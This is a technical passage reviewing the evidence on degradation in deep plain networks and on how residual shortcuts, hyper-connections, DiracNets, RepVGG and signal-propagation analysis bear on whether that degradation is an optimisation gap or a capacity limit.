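These errors were measured on the 50,000 validation images, so the rise from 27.94 to 28.54 per cent amounts to 300 images. He and colleagues did not report repeated runs for these networks, so the rise would be weak evidence on its own. The training curves matter more. They show that the 34-layer plain network had a higher training error than the 18-layer one throughout training, whereas the 34-layer residual network had a considerably lower training error than the 18-layer residual network.

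Shortcuts reduced the final error by 3.5 percentage points at 34 layers but hardly changed it at 18, although they made training faster at first. If shortcuts helped mainly by letting each block compute more useful functions, they should have reduced the final error at 18 layers too. This suggests that they remove a difficulty that grows with depth, although the benefit of more useful functions could also grow with the number of blocks.

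Little of the improvement comes from extra weights. When He and colleagues replaced the zero-filled shortcuts with trainable projections, matrices that map the input to the new number of channels, the error fell from 25.03 to 24.52 per cent. Using projections on every shortcut reduced it to 24.19. The plain network's error was 28.54 per cent, so the shortcuts without weights had already achieved about four fifths of the total reduction.

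Error kept falling with depth in larger residual networks built from three-layer blocks, from 22.85 per cent at 50 layers to 21.75 at 101 and 21.43 at 152. Plain networks built from blocks of this kind got worse with depth, as other plain networks had.

### From 20 to 1,202 layers on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues were able to test more depths. They trained plain networks with 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers for 64,000 steps, and training error rose with depth. At 110 layers the error was above 60 per cent. Random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90 per cent, so this network had learned something, but far less than the 20-layer one.

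A learning rate of 0.1 was slightly too large for the 110-layer residual network to start converging, so He and colleagues used 0.01 for about the first 400 steps. Without this warm-up, the network started converging later but reached a similar accuracy. They did not describe a search for a learning rate that suited the 110-layer plain network, so some of its very high error may come from the learning rate schedule. The smoother rise in error from 20 to 56 layers is therefore better evidence of degradation.

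For the residual networks, test error fell with depth up to 110 layers:

| Layers | Weights (millions) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 | 8.75 |
| 32 | 0.46 | 7.51 |
| 44 | 0.66 | 7.17 |
| 56 | 0.85 | 6.97 |
| 110 | 1.7 | 6.43 |
| 1,202 | 19.4 | 7.93 |

Unlike the deep plain networks, whose training error shows degradation, the 1,202-layer network in the last row fitted its training data about as well as the 110-layer one. Its training error was below 0.1 per cent, or fewer than 50 of the 50,000 images, and the 110-layer network's was similar. It did worse on test images by much more than chance variation, since five runs at 110 layers averaged 6.61 per cent test error with a standard deviation of 0.16. The extra test error is therefore a larger gap between training and test error, which He and colleagues attributed to overfitting because 19.4 million weights are a lot for such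 a small dataset.

He and colleagues had proposed that shortcuts help because a good block often changes its input only slightly. To test this, they measured the standard deviation of each layer's output, just after batch normalisation, in trained networks. It was generally smaller in residual networks than in plain ones, and it shrank as the residual networks got deeper. The comparison with plain networks is hard to interpret, because the next layer's normalisation cancels the overall size of a plain layer's output. The size matters more at the end of a residual block, where the output is added to the signal on the shortcut, and the shrinking values there fit the proposal.

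### Slow training or a dead end

Kaiming He and colleagues reported that the gradients in their plain networks had "healthy norms", and concluded that vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the problem. This is a limited test, because gradients can have ordinary norms even when the product of the layers' Jacobians is badly conditioned. Batch normalisation can also make gradients grow from layer to layer in an untrained plain network.

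"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" also reports that the degradation remained after three times as many training steps. The paper's conjecture is that deep plain networks converge at exponentially low rates, and tripling the steps can't rule this out. If each of the 16 extra layers in the 34-layer network cut the rate of convergence by a quarter, for example, that network would need about 100 times as many steps as the 18-layer one to make the same progress, so tripling the steps would make little difference.

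However, a uniform slowdown of that size doesn't fit the ImageNet results. The 34-layer plain network came within 0.6 points of the 18-layer one after the same amount of training, which a network learning 100 times more slowly could hardly have done. If the conjecture is right for that network, the slowdown must mostly affect the later part of training. Training may instead have settled near a poor stationary point, and no finite run can rule out either explanation.

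### A replication with equivalent networks

Yu and Tomasi (2019), in *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability*, repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with simpler networks. They removed batch normalisation and put a shortcut around every single convolution instead of every pair. This makes plain and residual networks exactly equivalent in what they can compute. For a layer with matrix $W$,

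$$\text{ReLU}(x + Wx) = \text{ReLU}\big((I + W)x\big),$$

so a plain layer with the matrix $I + W$ does the same thing. In a convolution, the conversion adds 1 to the central weight that connects each channel to itself.

The two kinds of network then differ only in where training starts. Plain networks started from the usual random weights, while residual networks started with much smaller random weights in $W$, which is equivalent to starting a plain network with every layer close to the identity. If weight decay acts on $W$ in both cases, gradient descent also takes equivalent steps, apart from rounding errors.

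Yu and Tomasi trained each combination of depth and start ten times, for 200 epochs (passes through the data) each time. Going from 32 to 44 layers raised the average training loss from 0.13 to 0.46 with the plain start, and from 0.055 to 0.083 with the residual start. Learning rate confounds the plain-start comparison. The 44-layer network with that start used a rate of 0.001 because its loss didn't fall at higher rates, while all the other networks used 0.01. It may have made less progress in 200 epochs because of the lower rate.

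A separate set of runs includes 20-layer networks and allows a cleaner comparison:

| Layers | Plain network, usual start | Residual network | Plain network, residual start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| 32 | 0.123 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| 44 | 0.495 | 0.074 | 0.073 |

When depth increased from 20 to 32 layers at the same learning rate, the plain network's training loss rose by 70 per cent and the residual network's by 13 per cent. Degradation therefore occurs even without a change in learning rate, though it is less severe.

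The last column shows that a 44-layer plain network can represent a solution with a loss of 0.073, which it reached from the residual start. The 0.495 it reached from the usual start is therefore at least 0.42 above its optimal loss. The network could also train at a learning rate of 0.01 from the residual start, so it had needed a smaller rate because of its starting weights, not its architecture. Weight decay was too weak to explain the difference, since the training loss was at least 80 times as large as the penalty.

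Even with the residual start, the loss rose from 0.041 at 20 layers to 0.073 at 44. Shortcuts without normalisation reduced the degradation but did not eliminate it.

Training from the usual initialization did not bring the network near the identity. In a 32-layer plain network, the absolute values of the weights connecting each channel to itself at the centre of the filter added up to 67 before training and 72 after. With the residual initialization, the total was about 1,100 before and 1,000 after. Training stayed close to where it began in both cases, in distant regions of the same loss surface.

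Yu and Tomasi considered whether training gets stuck or is only slow, and favoured the second explanation, partly by analogy with theorems about linear networks. They also trained 13 pairs of 20-layer plain and residual networks for 1,200 epochs. Both kinds reached a loss of 0.002, the residual ones almost always sooner, so at 20 layers the difference is in speed. They did not train the 44-layer networks for that long, so the plain ones may not catch up at that depth, where the gap is widest.

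They attribute the difference in speed to the added connections, which send most of a channel's gradient back along the same channel. They counted the channels in which this part of the gradient outweighed the sum of all the other parts. Averaged over training, the share of such channels near the output was 4.06 times as high in residual networks as in plain ones, but in the first layer it was only 1.24 times as high. In networks with batch normalisation and two-layer blocks, the first-layer ratio was 0.99. If this mechanism were the main reason that deep plain networks train badly, one would expect a clear difference in the first layer, which the gradient reaches last.

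### Equal size but different functions

The equivalence does not hold for the networks that He and colleagues used, because their shortcuts go around two layers with a ReLU in between. Mijoski and Karbevski (2026), in *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?*, worked out when a plain block can compute the same function as a residual block of the same width. They considered blocks without biases, $x + W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 x)$, whose hidden layer is at least as wide as the input.

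Their proof splits ReLU into two parts,

$$\text{ReLU}(t) = \tfrac12|t| + \tfrac12 t.$$

Reversing the sign of a hidden unit's input weights leaves the first part unchanged and reverses the second. A plain block can therefore imitate the shortcut only if reversing some of its units happens to add exactly $x$ to the output. With $W_1 = I$ and $W_2 = -I$ this works, since

$$x - \text{ReLU}(x) = -\text{ReLU}(-x).$$

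But if we change $W_2$ to $-0.9\,I$, no plain block of the same width computes the same function. Mijoski and Karbevski proved that this is true for almost every choice of weights when the input has at least two entries. If the input has $d$ entries, adding $d$ hidden units to the plain block is generally enough for it to compute the same function.

So when He and colleagues compared a plain and a residual network of equal size, they also changed the set of functions available. The 3.5-point advantage of shortcuts at 34 layers could in principle result from a difference in optimal loss as well as easier training. The theorem doesn't establish such a difference, because two networks that never compute exactly the same function may still fit a training set equally well. It also doesn't affect the comparison between shallow and deep plain networks, where the nesting argument applies.

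### Newer comparisons

These depth series are now of little use as guides to design, because every frontier architecture uses shortcuts or a variant of them, as Mijoski and Karbevski point out. Two recent comparisons include plain networks, but these are too shallow to test for degradation.

Fischer and Pitts (2026), in *The Effective Depth Paradox*, trained plain VGG networks (an image-recognition family from 2014) with 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers and residual networks with 18, 34 and 50 layers on CIFAR-10. All the networks used batch normalisation and the same training schedule. The plain networks' accuracy soon levelled off with depth, while the residual networks continued to improve. This doesn't show that adding layers made the plain networks worse. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of shortcuts, because VGG networks differ from residual networks in other ways, such as ending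 in three fully connected layers instead of one.

The experiments in *ResNet* (2025) come closer to isolating the effect of shortcut connections, but they cover only one depth. Removing the shortcuts from an 18-layer ResNet slowed convergence, raised the training loss and left very small gradients in the early layers. Kaiming He and colleagues had found that 18-layer networks reached almost the same final accuracy on ImageNet with and without shortcuts, so the size of the effect at this depth probably depends on the training set-up.

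## Experiments in which a better solution is available but not found

A plain and a residual network of equal size usually compute different sets of functions, which makes it hard to tell why one trains to a lower loss. The comparison is easier to interpret when one architecture can compute everything that the other can. Suppose that architecture A can copy architecture B, and that training brings B to a loss of $L_B$. A's optimal loss is then at most $L_B$. If training leaves A at a higher loss $L_A$, it follows that

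$$\text{optimisation gap of A} \;\ge\; L_A - L_B.$$

This bound holds even if A's optimal loss is unknown. B's trained weights, translated into A, are a better solution that training A did not find. The same reasoning applies when a single architecture reaches different losses from different starting weights.

### More flexible shortcuts

The 110-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 has 54 blocks of two layers, and each shortcut adds the block's input $x$ unchanged. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, replaced these shortcuts with versions that scale $x$, multiply it by a trainable matrix or pass it through a gate like those in highway networks:

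$$g(x) = \sigma(W_g x + b_g), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

They trained each version five times and reported the median:

| On the shortcut | On the block's layers | Starting bias $b_g$ | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $F(x)$ | – | 6.61 |
| $0.5\,x$ | $F(x)$ | – | above 20 |
| $0.5\,x$ | $0.5\,F(x)$ | – | 12.35 |
| $(1-g)\,x$ | $F(x)$ | 0 | 12.86 |
| $(1-g)\,x$ | $F(x)$ | −6 | 6.91 |
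| $(1-g)\,x$ | $g\,F(x)$ | −6 | 8.70 |
| $(1-g)\,x$ | $g\,F(x)$ | −7 | 9.81 |
| 1×1 convolution of $x$ | $F(x)$ | – | 12.22 |
| $x$ with half its entries dropped at random | $F(x)$ | – | above 20 |

A 1×1 convolution multiplies the channels at each pixel by a trainable matrix, so it can act as the identity. A gate on the shortcut alone can come arbitrarily close to the identity, because a very negative bias brings $g$ close to zero. Both versions therefore have an optimal loss no higher than the original network's. He and colleagues nevertheless found higher training errors with the convolution and with the gate when its bias started at 0. They concluded that the cause was optimisation problems rather than a lack of representational ability.

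That conclusion depends on the training curves, because a network can have a lower test error than another despite a higher training loss. In the same paper, a 164-layer network with normalisation and ReLU moved to the front of each layer ended with a slightly higher training loss than the original design but a lower test error, 5.46 per cent against 5.93.

Weight decay does not explain the convolution's result, since batch normalisation follows each convolution and removes the price of identity weights.

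The gated network's final error also depended on its starting bias, even though the architecture was the same. The error was 12.86 per cent from a bias of 0 and 6.91 per cent from −6. At a bias of 0, each gate lets through about half of $x$, so less than $10^{-16}$ of the signal remains on the direct path after 54 gates. At −6, each gate lets through 99.75 per cent, and about 87 per cent remains after all 54. Training could have closed the gates from a bias of 0 too, but it reached a worse solution.

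The harm seems to grow with the number of blocks. In the 2015 comparison on ImageNet, trainable projections on all 16 shortcuts of a 34-layer network slightly reduced the error. On CIFAR-10, 1×1 convolutions on the shortcuts of a 54-block network nearly doubled the error. In preliminary runs of a 101-layer network on ImageNet, He and colleagues also found that the altered shortcuts gave a clearly higher training error, and they stopped those runs early to save computing resources.

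In theory, the network with $0.5\,x$ on its shortcuts could also copy the original if every block halved the scale of the signal and the last layer multiplied it by $2^{54}$. This would work with ReLU because scaling its input by a positive number scales its output equally. In practice, the signal would become so small that the constant in batch normalisation would dominate it unless the convolution weights grew enormously, and weight decay penalises large weights. This network's failure is therefore weaker evidence than the other two failures.

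He and colleagues searched for a good starting bias for the gates but used one learning-rate schedule throughout. Training with another schedule, or with 1×1 convolutions that start as the identity, might have reached the better solution. The shortfall would still be due to optimisation, but it would be easier to fix.

### Several residual streams

Flexible shortcuts have returned in large language models, and these newer ones do start as ordinary shortcuts. Most language models are Transformers, which alternate attention layers, where information moves between positions in the text, with feed-forward layers that process each position separately. Each layer normally has a shortcut. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replaced the single vector on the shortcut path with $n$ vectors, called streams. If these are the rows of a matrix $X_l$, layer $l$ computes

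$$X_{l+1} = H_l X_l + w_l\, F_l\big(r_l^{\top} X_l\big).$$

The weights $r_l$ combine the streams into the layer's input, $w_l$ distributes the layer's output among the streams, and the $n \times n$ matrix $H_l$ mixes the streams. All three are trainable and can depend on the input. With one stream and all three equal to 1, the formula reduces to $x + F(x)$.

Zhu and colleagues trained models with about a billion weights on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and measured the loss on held-out text:

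| Shortcut | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.811 |
| Hyper-connections, 1 stream | 2.819 |
| Hyper-connections, 2 streams | 2.802 |
| Hyper-connections, 4 streams | 2.781 |
| Hyper-connections, 8 streams | 2.778 |

The one-stream version of hyper-connections can copy the ordinary network and starts out identical to it, yet its final loss was 0.008 higher. A version without a tanh in the formula for the weights ended 0.011 higher. Differences this small could be chance, but the extra freedom didn't lower the loss. With two or more streams, the loss fell below the ordinary network's, and none of the runs with hyper-connections had loss spikes. The lower loss fits either hypothesis, since additional streams let the network carry more information between layers.

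Training became less reliable in a larger model. In *mHC*, a paper from the AI company DeepSeek, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) report that a 27-billion-weight model with four streams had unstable gradients and a sudden surge in its loss around step 12,000. They traced the problem to the mixing matrices. A signal passing from an early layer to a later one is multiplied by all the matrices in between, and nothing kept the product of these matrices close to the identity. They measured the product's gain by its largest absolute row sum for signals going forward and its largest absolute column sum for gradients going back. The gain peaked at about 3,000. Sixty matrices that each amplify the signal by 14 per cent would produce a gain of roughly that size.

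A lack of capacity can't explain such a surge, because the model's own weights from shortly before it gave a lower loss.

DeepSeek's remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires each mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to 1. A product of such matrices is also doubly stochastic, so its gain is exactly 1. The method makes all the entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. This only approximates the constraint, and the measured gain reached about 1.6. With mHC, the 27-billion-weight model trained without the surge, and its final loss was 0.021 below that of an ordinary residual model.

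A two-stream example shows how the constraint works. The matrix

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

leaves the average of the two streams unchanged but multiplies the difference between them by 0.8. After ten such steps only 11 per cent of the difference remains. The signal can't explode, but strong mixing makes the streams alike, which defeats the purpose of having several. Trained models seem to avoid this by hardly mixing at all. According to *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), their doubly stochastic matrices end up close to the identity, and this may be why they are stable.

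DeepSeek's model with ordinary, unconstrained hyper-connections still beat the ordinary residual model on all eight benchmarks, for example by 53.2 to 46.7 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. mHC also computes the read and write weights differently, so it isn't exactly a special case of the unconstrained architecture.

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, separated these changes in a series of 15-billion-weight models with four streams. The losses are for held-out text:

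| Read and write weights | Mixing matrix | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shortcut | – | 1.678 |
| Trainable | Unconstrained | 1.657 |
| Trainable | Doubly stochastic | 1.659 |
| Trainable | Identity | 1.660 |
| Fixed | Unconstrained | 1.660 |
| Fixed | Doubly stochastic | 1.678 |

The versions in the three rows with trainable read and write weights are nested, because an unconstrained matrix can be doubly stochastic and a doubly stochastic matrix can come arbitrarily close to the identity. At this size, the losses follow the order that nesting implies for the optimal losses, with the most flexible version lowest, but the differences are tiny.

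The last row is a useful check. With fixed weights, each layer reads the average of the streams, $m_l$, and adds its output to every stream. A doubly stochastic matrix does not change the average, so

$$m_{l+1} = m_l + F_l(m_l),$$

and the four streams compute exactly what an ordinary residual network does. The two losses agree to three decimal places. The lower loss in the other rows therefore comes from weighting the outputs of earlier layers differently, and a single ordinary stream has no such weights. Here the extra functions probably matter, in addition to any effect on training.

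The order reversed under harsher conditions, when Zhang and colleagues trained 230-billion-weight models with 64 layers at ten times the reference learning rate. The model with doubly stochastic mixing had loss spikes and gradient spikes of up to about 1.9 million, while the model with identity mixing stayed stable. Since the first model can approximate the second arbitrarily closely, its worse result was not due to a lack of capacity.

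Other causes probably contributed besides mixing. In one case Zhang and colleagues examined, the first very large values came from a feed-forward layer. They also found a matrix whose row sums were 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 after the 20 rescalings, so mixing could amplify values that were already too large. The experiment combined a high learning rate, great depth and many specialised feed-forward layers, so it can't separate their effects.

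Several 2026 models use some version of this design. DeepSeek (2026) released its V4 models on 24 April with mHC in place of ordinary shortcuts, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the stability of signals across layers as the reason. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a 314-billion-weight model from Motif Technologies that uses mHC with a further restriction. The original method allows write weights of up to 2, which caused extremely large values to build up in a model with 53 layers, so the company gradually lowered the limit to 1 during training. According to Zhang and colleagues, Tencent's Hy4 preview leaves out mixing altogether.

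In these cases, engineers removed functions that the network could compute, because training was more reliable without them. But optimisation does not account for everything, since the loss also depends on what the network can represent. *xHC* (2026) reports training losses for 18-billion-weight models of 1.799 with ordinary shortcuts and 1.776 with mHC. In a smaller model, going from 4 to 16 streams lowered mHC's loss by only 0.006. *xHC* attributes this to each layer writing multiples of the same output to every stream, which limits how much new information extra streams can hold.

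### Shortcuts that fold into the weights

Some shortcuts can be removed after training without changing the function the network computes. This leaves a plain network with the same training loss, so a plain network of that shape can do as well as the one with shortcuts.

The simplest case is a shortcut around a single convolution, where $x + Wx = (I + W)x$. Two years before Yu and Tomasi used this identity to compare starting points, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2017), in *DiracNets*, built it into the weights themselves. Each convolution in a DiracNet has the kernel

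$$\hat{W} = \operatorname{diag}(a)\, I + \operatorname{diag}(b)\, W_{\text{norm}},$$

where $I$ is the identity kernel and each filter in $W_{\text{norm}}$ has length 1. The entries of $a$ start at 1 and those of $b$ at 0.1, so every layer initially passes on most of its input. Setting $a = 0$ recovers any ordinary kernel. A DiracNet and a plain network of the same size therefore compute exactly the same set of functions and have the same optimal loss.

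Zagoruyko and Komodakis trained plain networks and DiracNets on CIFAR-10. The two were equally accurate at 10 and 16 layers. At 34 layers, the plain network reached 91.2 per cent on validation images and the DiracNet 92.8. The plain network's accuracy fell to 88 per cent at 52 layers. At 100 layers it reached only 40 per cent on both training and validation images, while the DiracNet reached 92.4 per cent on validation images.

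Folding that DiracNet's kernels gives the 100-layer plain network much better weights than ordinary training found. The 92.4 per cent is for validation images, but a network that classifies new images this well is unlikely to do much worse on its training images. All of these networks had batch normalisation, so training failed at 100 layers even with the usual control on signal sizes.

The experiment doesn't isolate what made training succeed. The DiracNet starts near the identity, but it also takes different gradient steps, because training adjusts $a$, $b$ and $W_{\text{norm}}$ instead of the kernel itself, and $a$ and $b$ are exempt from weight decay. Yu and Tomasi changed only the starting weights, so their experiment tests the effect of the starting point more cleanly.

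The original ResNet comparison did not show how much of the residual network's advantage comes from a lower optimal loss, but DiracNets help to estimate it. On ImageNet, the 34-layer DiracNet had a top-1 error of 27.79 per cent, compared with 27.17 for a 34-layer ResNet with the same number of weights, and their training curves were very similar. Plain layers can therefore come within about 0.6 points of residual ones at this size, so differences in what the networks can represent account for little of the 3.5-point gap in the 2015 experiment. This estimate is rough because the two papers tested their networks differently.

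On the smaller CIFAR datasets, DiracNets lagged further behind. A DiracNet with 28 layers and 36.5 million weights had an error of 21.54 per cent on CIFAR-100, against 19.25 per cent for a residual network of the same size. Zagoruyko and Komodakis attributed this to weaker regularisation. If they are right, the networks differ in how well they generalise, not in how closely they fit the training data.

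*RepVGG* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) added extra paths to the network during training. Each block sums the outputs of a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution and an identity path, each with its own batch normalisation, and applies ReLU to the sum. After training, three steps turn the block into a single 3×3 convolution.

First, the normalisation goes into the kernel. A trained network uses a fixed mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ for each channel, so normalisation with scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ only multiplies and adds:

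$$\gamma\,\frac{Wx - \mu}{s} + \beta = \frac{\gamma}{s}\,Wx + \Big(\beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{s}\Big).$$

Next, the 1×1 kernel and the identity become 3×3 kernels that are zero everywhere except at the centre. Finally, the three kernels and the three biases are each added up. Take a single channel whose 3×3 kernel has 0.2 at its centre, with $\gamma/s = 2$. The 1×1 weight is −0.3 with $\gamma/s = 1$, and the identity branch has $\gamma/s = 0.5$. The central weight of the combined kernel is

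$$2 \times 0.2 - 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.6,$$

and the other eight weights are twice their original values.

This conversion is exact, apart from rounding, provided that the branches have the same stride and aligned padding, and that any identity branch has equal input and output dimensions. Normalisation must also use its fixed averages. During training, the standard deviations change with every batch, so the branches have no single equivalent kernel, and the branched network follows a different path from a plain one even though both can end at the same function.

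Ding and colleagues exceeded 80 per cent top-1 accuracy on ImageNet this way, to their knowledge a first for a plain network, and described the temporary branches as critical for training. VGG-16, the best-known older plain design, reaches a little over 72 per cent with batch normalisation. That difference overstates the effect of the branches, because the networks also differ in size and training. The result shows that good plain solutions exist on a large dataset at moderate depth. Ding and colleagues did not set out to train very deep networks, so their result is weaker evidence about degradation than the 100-layer DiracNet.

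This kind of folding doesn't work when the shortcut spans a nonlinearity. For example, the block $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$, where $x$ is a single number, has a slope of 1 for negative inputs and 2 for positive ones. A single ReLU unit can't compute this function because it has a slope of zero on one side.

Extra units that copy $x$ solve the problem. *RMNet* (2021) gives a procedure for adding them to a trained two-layer ResNet block, with one copying filter for each input channel. The conversion is exact when $x$ has no negative entries, as in the original ResNet. In the 2016 paper by He and colleagues, the blocks apply no ReLU after the addition, so $x$ can have negative entries. ReLU would set these to zero in the copy, so such blocks need a different conversion.

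If a plain network widened in this way is trained from random weights and ends with a higher training loss than the original ResNet, the difference is again an optimisation gap.

### Starting from a known solution

Training a deeper network can also start from the shallow network's solution. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (*Net2Net*, 2016) enlarged trained networks without changing what they compute, then continued training. To add a layer to a ReLU network, they inserted one with identity weights.

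A network that grows in this way starts with the shallow network's training loss, so it could do worse than the shallow network only if further training raised the loss. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens found that their enlarged networks reached good accuracy sooner than networks trained from random weights. But they wanted to save training time and used networks that also trained well from scratch, so the experiment didn't test whether a good starting point helps when ordinary training fails.

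In *Avoiding Degradation in Deep Feed-Forward Networks by Phasing Out Skip-Connections*, Monti, Tootoonian and Cao (2018) studied a case closer to the plain networks that degrade. They trained networks with shortcuts and penalised the shortcuts until they disappeared, which left a plain network at the end of training. On handwritten digits, clothing images and the two CIFAR datasets, this greatly reduced degradation compared with ordinary plain training, and the results were often competitive with ResNets. As with DiracNets, the final weights belong to a plain network, so they are a solution that direct training did not find. The remaining layers had to adapt as the shortcuts weakened, whereas RepVGG's branches can be removed algebraically in one step.

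A trained network can also help train a deeper one. In *FitNets*, Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014) trained thin, deep plain networks with the help of a wider, shallower teacher. They first trained the lower half of the deep network to predict the outputs of a middle layer in the teacher. This target is close to the early layers, so their gradients pass through fewer layers. They then trained the whole network on both the correct labels and the teacher's predicted probabilities, a method called distillation. He and colleagues list a test error of 8.39 per cent for the resulting network on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.61 per cent for the 110-layer ResNet.

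FitNets show that guidance from a teacher network can lead a deep plain network to weights that work well. They are weaker evidence about the optimisation gap, because the teacher's probabilities contain information that the labels lack. That information can help a student do better on new images without fitting the original labels any more closely. A test of the gap would need to compare the loss on the original labels with and without the teacher.

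A more direct experiment would insert 36 identity layers into a trained 20-layer plain network and continue training the resulting 56-layer network with the usual loss and learning rates. If the loss stayed at the shallow network's level or fell, the problem with ordinary training would be reaching this region of weight space from random weights. If the loss rose and stayed high, the training steps themselves would be moving the network away from a good solution it already had.

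The closest result to this test comes from Yu and Tomasi's 44-layer plain network, which trained far better when every layer started close to the identity. But it did not start from a trained shallow network, and its final training loss was 0.032 higher than that of the 20-layer network with the same kind of start. By the nesting argument, the 44-layer network could have matched the 20-layer network's loss, so even its better run ended at least 0.032 above the lowest loss it could reach.

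## Analysis of signals and gradients before training, with and without shortcuts

The weights of an untrained network come from a known distribution, so researchers can calculate the typical size of its signals and gradients, and how distinguishable different inputs remain at the last layer, without training it. These calculations can help explain why the starting weights made such a difference to Yu and Tomasi's 44-layer plain network.

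### Signal size in wide random networks

The value of a unit in a layer with $m$ inputs is a sum of $m$ terms, each a random weight times an input. If $m$ is large and the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/m$, the sum approximately follows a normal distribution, whatever the activation function. This distribution has mean zero, so its variance determines it.

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, used this to follow a signal from layer to layer. Let $q^l$ be the variance of the values $h^l$, $\sigma_b^2$ the variance of the biases and $g$ a standard normal variable. Then

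$$q^l = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{q^{l-1}}\,g)^2\big] + \sigma_b^2.$$

In tanh networks this variance often settles at a fixed value $q$ within about four layers. The formula is exact only for infinitely wide layers, but it closely matched simulations with 1,000 units per layer.

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, derived the corresponding rule for gradients. When all layers have the same width, each step back towards the input multiplies the mean squared gradient by

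$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q}\,g)^2\big].$$

The derivation treats the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass. The two passes use the same weights, but the predicted rates agreed well with the gradients that Schoenholz and colleagues measured in random networks of 240 layers.

Over 50 layers, the mean squared gradient shrinks to 0.005 of its original value if $\chi = 0.9$ and grows 117-fold if $\chi = 1.1$. The gradient's length changes by the square roots of these factors, so it shrinks to 7 per cent or grows 11-fold.

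ReLU has a slope of 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest, so $\chi = \sigma_w^2/2$. The usual ReLU initialisation sets $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, which makes $\chi = 1$ and keeps $q$ constant. Signals and gradients then keep the same average size at any depth, so something other than average size must explain why deep plain ReLU networks train badly with this initialisation.

### Inputs that become too alike

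A network also has to keep different inputs apart. Let $c$ be the correlation between a layer's values for two inputs. Poole and colleagues derived a map that gives $c$ in each layer from $c$ in the layer before. The slope of this map at $c = 1$ is again $\chi$. If $\chi$ is below 1, two similar inputs become more alike with each layer, until the network computes nearly the same output for every input. If $\chi$ is above 1, they become less alike until little of their similarity remains. Gradients vanish in the first case and explode in the second, because a gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change.

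Schoenholz and colleagues tested whether this predicts which networks can train. In their theory, the correlation's distance from its final value shrinks with depth $l$ as $e^{-l/\xi}$, where $\xi$ is a number of layers that depends on the initialisation. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and training worked up to a depth of about $6\xi$, where 0.25% of the initial deviation is left. This limit is about 57 layers at $\chi = 0.9$, where $\xi$ is 9.5 layers, and about 600 layers at $\chi = 0.99$.

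Dropout separates the size of gradients from the correlation between inputs. Near $\chi = 1$, it leaves gradient sizes stable but disturbs even identical inputs differently, which keeps $\xi$ finite. Even with very little dropout, networks deeper than about 100 layers failed to train, so stable gradient sizes were not enough to make them trainable. The value of $\xi$ predicted this depth limit well.

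Schoenholz and colleagues present their criterion as a necessary condition for training. Their runs lasted between 200 and 14,000 steps, so some networks that failed might have trained with more steps. Their framework also doesn't cover ReLU, for which the variance may have no fixed value to settle at.

With the usual initialisation and no biases, however, ReLU has a simple correlation map of its own:

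$$c_{\text{next}} = \frac{1}{\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-c^2} + (\pi - \arccos c)\,c\Big).$$

Suppose two inputs start with $c = 0$. ReLU makes all values non-negative, so even unrelated signals now overlap. Each has a mean of $\sqrt{q/2\pi}$ and a mean square of $q/2$. The mean product is $q/2\pi$, which is $1/\pi$ of the mean square, so the correlation rises to 0.318 in a single layer. Repeating the step gives:

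| Layers | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.318 |
| 2 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.605 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.99 |

After 50 layers, the distance between the two signals is about 11 per cent of its original value, although both still have the right size. Training has to separate this small difference from the large part the signals share. The distance shrinks gradually because the slope of the map at $c = 1$ is exactly 1. With a slope below 1, it would shrink exponentially.

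Untrained transformers have a related problem called rank collapse. An attention layer replaces the vector at each position with a weighted average of vectors from several positions, and before training, these weights are often nearly equal. The vectors therefore become alike, and the matrix that holds them approaches rank one. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) describes representations that are almost identical after only 12 layers.

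*Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) showed that rank collapse makes the gradients of the queries and keys vanish. Queries and keys determine the weights used to average the vectors. If all the vectors are the same, their average doesn't depend on the weights, so a small change in a query or key doesn't change the output. The paper also showed that scaling down the residual branches (the paths that compute $F(x)$) according to depth prevents the collapse.

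*Mind the Gap* (2024) traces the collapse to a gap between the two largest eigenvalues of the attention matrix. Each row of this matrix sums to 1, so whatever the vectors have in common passes through at full strength, while the smaller eigenvalues shrink the differences between them. The gap can also make representations collapse as the text gets longer, which speeds up the collapse with depth.

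### Equal stretching in every direction

The factor $\chi$ is an average over all directions in which a signal can change, so it can equal 1 even when the network scales changes in different directions very differently. An example is a linear network of 50 wide layers whose weight matrices are square, with independent normal entries of variance $1/m$. The mean squared singular value of the matrices' product is 1. But the logarithm of a squared singular value of a single matrix averages about −1, and these averages add up over the layers, so the geometric mean of the product's singular values is about $e^{-25}$, or $10^{-11}$. A few directions carry nearly all of the signal, and the product's condition number is very large.

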